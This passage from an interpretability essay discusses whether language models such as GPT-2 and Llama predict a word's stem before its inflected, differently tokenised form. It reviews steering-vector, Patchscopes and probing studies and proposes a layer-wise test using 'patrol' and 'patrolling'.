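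The estimate stopped at the stem more often for some endings than for others. For plurals, the top token was correct in all 42 cases. For nouns ending in "-ness", it was correct in 7 of 48 cases and a stem in 35. Xia and Kalita describe a consistent preference for correct forms over stems, but the "-ness" results show a preference for stems.

### Capitalising a word that then splits

The experiment that comes closest to testing the stem hypothesis uses capital letters instead of endings. GPT-2 has a token for "purple" but splits "Purple" into "Pur" and "ple". If the model first predicts "purple" where the word should be capitalized, it therefore has to switch to "Pur", which spells only part of the word, much as it would with "patrol" and "patrolling".

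Merullo and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, a small 24-layer model from 2019. They saved an MLP's output from a run in which the model capitalised a colour word, such as changing "brown" to "Brown". They then built prompts that repeated three random words and a target word, so that the model would normally write the target again in lower case. When they replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers with the saved vector, the capitalised target became the top token in 53.5 per cent of cases. A similar vector for the past tense succeeded in only 7.8 per cent.

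To test the effect of tokenization, Merullo and colleagues compared 100 words that stay a single token when capitalised with 100 that split into several. The first pieces of the split words, such as "Pur" for "Purple", were much less probable than the single capitalised tokens. They argue that a simple link between "purple" and "Pur" is unlikely because "Pur" begins many other words.

The arithmetic supports this. Let $h$ be the vector for the target word, $o$ the saved vector and $u_t$ the row of token $t$ in the unembedding matrix. If we ignore normalization and the remaining attention layers, the logit of token $t$ becomes

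$$z_t \approx u_t \cdot (h + o) = u_t \cdot h + u_t \cdot o$$

The last term is the same for every target word, so the saved vector can raise capitalised tokens as a group, but it cannot raise "Pur" only for "purple" and "Brown" only for "brown". That difference has to come from $h$. "Brown" probably has a row similar to that of "brown", so it starts with a high score when the target is "brown". "Pur" starts with a high score only if the vector for "purple" points towards it.

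The result is therefore evidence against one simple mechanism, in which adding the same vector to any word is enough to produce the first piece of its new form. It is much weaker evidence against a late conversion step, because the researchers replaced every MLP output in the last quarter of the model, where neurons that turn "Purple" into "Pur" would most likely be. The intervention may have disabled the components that the stem hypothesis requires.

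Word frequency is another possible cause, because tokenizers tend to split rarer words, and Merullo and colleagues do not report matching the two groups by frequency. They also measured only the first piece, so the experiment cannot show whether the model would have gone on to write "ple".

If the late MLPs are the problem, adding the change earlier should work better. Reif and colleagues did this at the input of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. For each type of change, they averaged the difference between the embeddings of two related words over many pairs. For "-ing" forms, the result is

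$$d_{\text{ing}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{v}\left(e_{v\text{-ing}} - e_{v}\right)$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of a verb such as "walk" and $N$ is the number of pairs. Adding $d_{\text{ing}}$ to the embedding of another verb gives a single vector for its "-ing" form, even if that form has no token. They then used Patchscopes to test whether the model would write the intended word, either from this vector directly or from the vectors it produced in the first ten layers. The table shows the success rates.

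| Change | Form has its own token: direct | After early layers | Form has no token: direct | After early layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letter | 80% | 89% | 72% | 85% |
| Plural noun | 92% | 96% | 30% | 56% |
| "-ing" form | 83% | 93% | 17% | 34% |
| Past tense | 71% | 81% | 9% | 29% |

Capitalised words without their own token did almost as well as those with one. So a larger and newer model can often turn a lowercase word plus a general change into the right series of pieces, if most of its layers are still to run. The two studies differ in too many ways for this to prove that the late MLPs explain the failure in GPT-2.

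For about 3,200 "-ing" forms without a token, the model wrote the right word in 17 per cent of cases directly and in 34 per cent when success at any of the first ten layers counted. Both rates are well above zero, even though the model had never received these words as single vectors. But the figures include both words that keep the stem's token at the front and words like "patrolling" that don't, and the successes may be concentrated in the easier group. The model was also copying a word instead of choosing one, as in the repetition test by Kaplan and colleagues.

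Reif and colleagues also applied the idea at the output, where they removed about 10,000 tokens for inflected and capitalised forms and scored each of these words by adding a score for the stem to a score for the change. After they trained only the vectors for the changes, the model averaged 62.1 on nine English benchmarks, compared with 62.9 for the original, although its score on one question-answering test fell by 8.3 points. The final vector evidently contains enough information to score a stem and its ending separately, but this result does not show whether the two became available at different depths.

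### Decoding the word and its ending

Probes can track a word's identity and inflection at every layer. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained such probes on 25 models in six languages. One probe predicted a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and another predicted its grammatical form, such as past tense or plural. For words of several tokens, they used the vector at the last token. The table gives their linear probes' accuracy on English text.

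| Model | Property | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Word identity | 86.4% | 79.6% | 74.9% |
| | Inflection | 91.2% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | Word identity | 98.0% | 86.5% | 77.2% |
| | Inflection | 94.2% | 97.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | Word identity | 90.6% | 73.7% | 60.9% |
| | Inflection | 92.9% | 97.3% | 91.5% |

A word and its grammatical form are both readable from the start, since the model has just received the word as input. The word later becomes less readable while its form stays equally readable, but this doesn't mean that the word comes first and produces the form.

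A probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising individual word forms. To check this, Li and Subramani gave each form a random label, trained the same probes on those labels and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. For inflection in Llama-3-8B, the difference was only 4 percentage points at the start of the model but 48 halfway through. The middle layers therefore seem to represent grammatical form in a way that many words share. For word identity, the difference never rose much above 14 points at the depths they report, so much of that probe's accuracy may come from recognising particular forms. The comparison between the two probes is also uneven, because there are far more words than grammatical categories to tell apart.

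Suppose a model stored "patrolling" as one vector, with no separate part for "patrol". With enough examples, one probe could learn to label that vector "patrol" and another to label it "-ing". Both probes would work in the same layer, even though the model had never combined a stem with an ending. To show that a model predicts the stem before the ending, researchers would need to look at the position before the word, find a layer where the stem is settled and the ending isn't, and change one without changing the other.

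Li and Subramani changed a word's inflection by adding the average difference between two grammatical forms to the word's vector. In most models, this flipped their own probe's prediction in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, but they did not measure what the models went on to write.

### A proposed test

There is no known direct test of the hypothesis on inflected words, though one may exist. The following design is a proposal.

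The test words would be verbs whose stem is a single token and whose inflected form starts with a different token. Reif and colleagues list about 3,200 "-ing" forms whose stems all have their own token, so their list would be a good place to look. They also found that models with fewer English words in their vocabulary, such as Llama-2, represent endings more consistently across words, so one of these models would be a sensible first choice.

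One comparison group would contain verbs whose "-ing" form keeps the stem as its first piece, and another would contain verbs whose "-ing" form is a single token. The verbs in all three groups should have similar frequencies. Each stem also needs a control token with similar spelling and frequency but unrelated meaning, such as "patron" for "patrol". If "patron" rises as much as "patrol" before "patrolling", the cause is probably spelling.

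Researchers should compare first tokens across these groups, because the probability of a whole word depends on how many tokens it takes. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* points out that an untrained model that assigns every token the same probability gives a one-token word a higher probability than a two-token word, by a factor equal to the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for Llama-2.

Each prompt would lead to one inflected verb without containing its stem, as the text about guards does for "patrolling". Researchers would keep only prompts after which the model usually writes the whole word. At the position before the word, they would then compare the logits of the stem and the first piece at each layer $j$:

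$$D_j = \left(z^{(j)}_{\text{patrol}} - z^{(j)}_{\text{pat}}\right) - \left(\bar z^{(j)}_{\text{patrol}} - \bar z^{(j)}_{\text{pat}}\right)$$

The bars denote averages over unrelated prompts. Subtracting these averages removes the constant preference for certain tokens that Belrose and colleagues found in the logit lens. The hypothesis predicts that $D_j$ is positive in the middle layers and negative later. The R-lens would be a better main measure than the tuned lens, which can show the output too early. Template directions for both "patrol" and "patrolling" would show whether the model has only the stem at that point or already has the inflected word.

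The second part of the test changes only the inflection. It starts from a text where the bare stem should come next, such as one about guards that ends with "Their job was to". Researchers would take verbs like "walk", whose bare and "-ing" forms are each a single token. For each verb, they would subtract the vector just before "walk" from the vector just before "walking", then average the differences across verbs. They would add this average at one layer just before "patrol" and let the model continue. None of the verbs should begin with "pat", so that the added vector cannot bring in that piece directly.

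If the model writes "pat" and then "rolling" after the vector is added, later layers must have worked out the first piece, because the vector did not supply it. Adding the vector near the output should fail even if the hypothesis is true, because too few layers remain to do the conversion. Testing verbs like "walk" that were not part of the average would show whether adding the vector works at all. If it turned "talk" into "talking" but left "patrol" unchanged, the problem would be the split.

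*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes another way to change a grammatical property. It adjusts a vector step by step to make one chosen next token more likely and another less likely, for instance "are" rather than "is" after "The key". That method would not suit this test because the researcher would have to choose "pat" as the target, so its appearance would prove nothing.

A switch to "pat" could still come from a direct link between the topic of guards, the "-ing" form and that piece. To test for this, researchers could remove the direction for "patrol" from the middle layers before "patrolling" and compare the effect with removing the direction for "guard" or "patron". If the stem is a step on the way to the output, "pat" should lose much more probability in the first case. The explanations predict different results:

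| Explanation | Readings before "patrolling" | Effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stem first, then a new split | "patrol" leads in the middle layers, ahead of the template for "patrolling"; "pat" overtakes it late | Adding "-ing" early enough gives "pat" and "rolling"; removing "patrol" lowers "pat" |
| Whole inflected word, then its tokens | The template for "patrolling" leads from the start; "patrol" appears only as its nearest token | Adding "-ing" may give "pat" and "rolling"; removing the template for "patrolling" lowers "pat" more than removing "patrol" |
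| Combined probability of many words | "pat" rises with the number of likely words that begin with it; "patrol" need not lead | Adding "-ing" raises the first pieces of all "-ing" words that fit, and "rolling" need not follow "pat" |
| Product of the reading method | The lead of "patrol" shrinks with a better lens, or "patron" rises just as much | Removing "patrol" has no more effect on "pat" than removing a control |

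The row for combined probability describes a model that predicts "pat" directly from the context, without either kind of conversion. Comparing prompts that have one likely word with prompts that have several would help to separate this explanation from the others. If "patrol" is the top prediction for both kinds of prompt, and "pat" gains probability only when more words that begin with it become likely, the model may be both converting and predicting "pat" directly.
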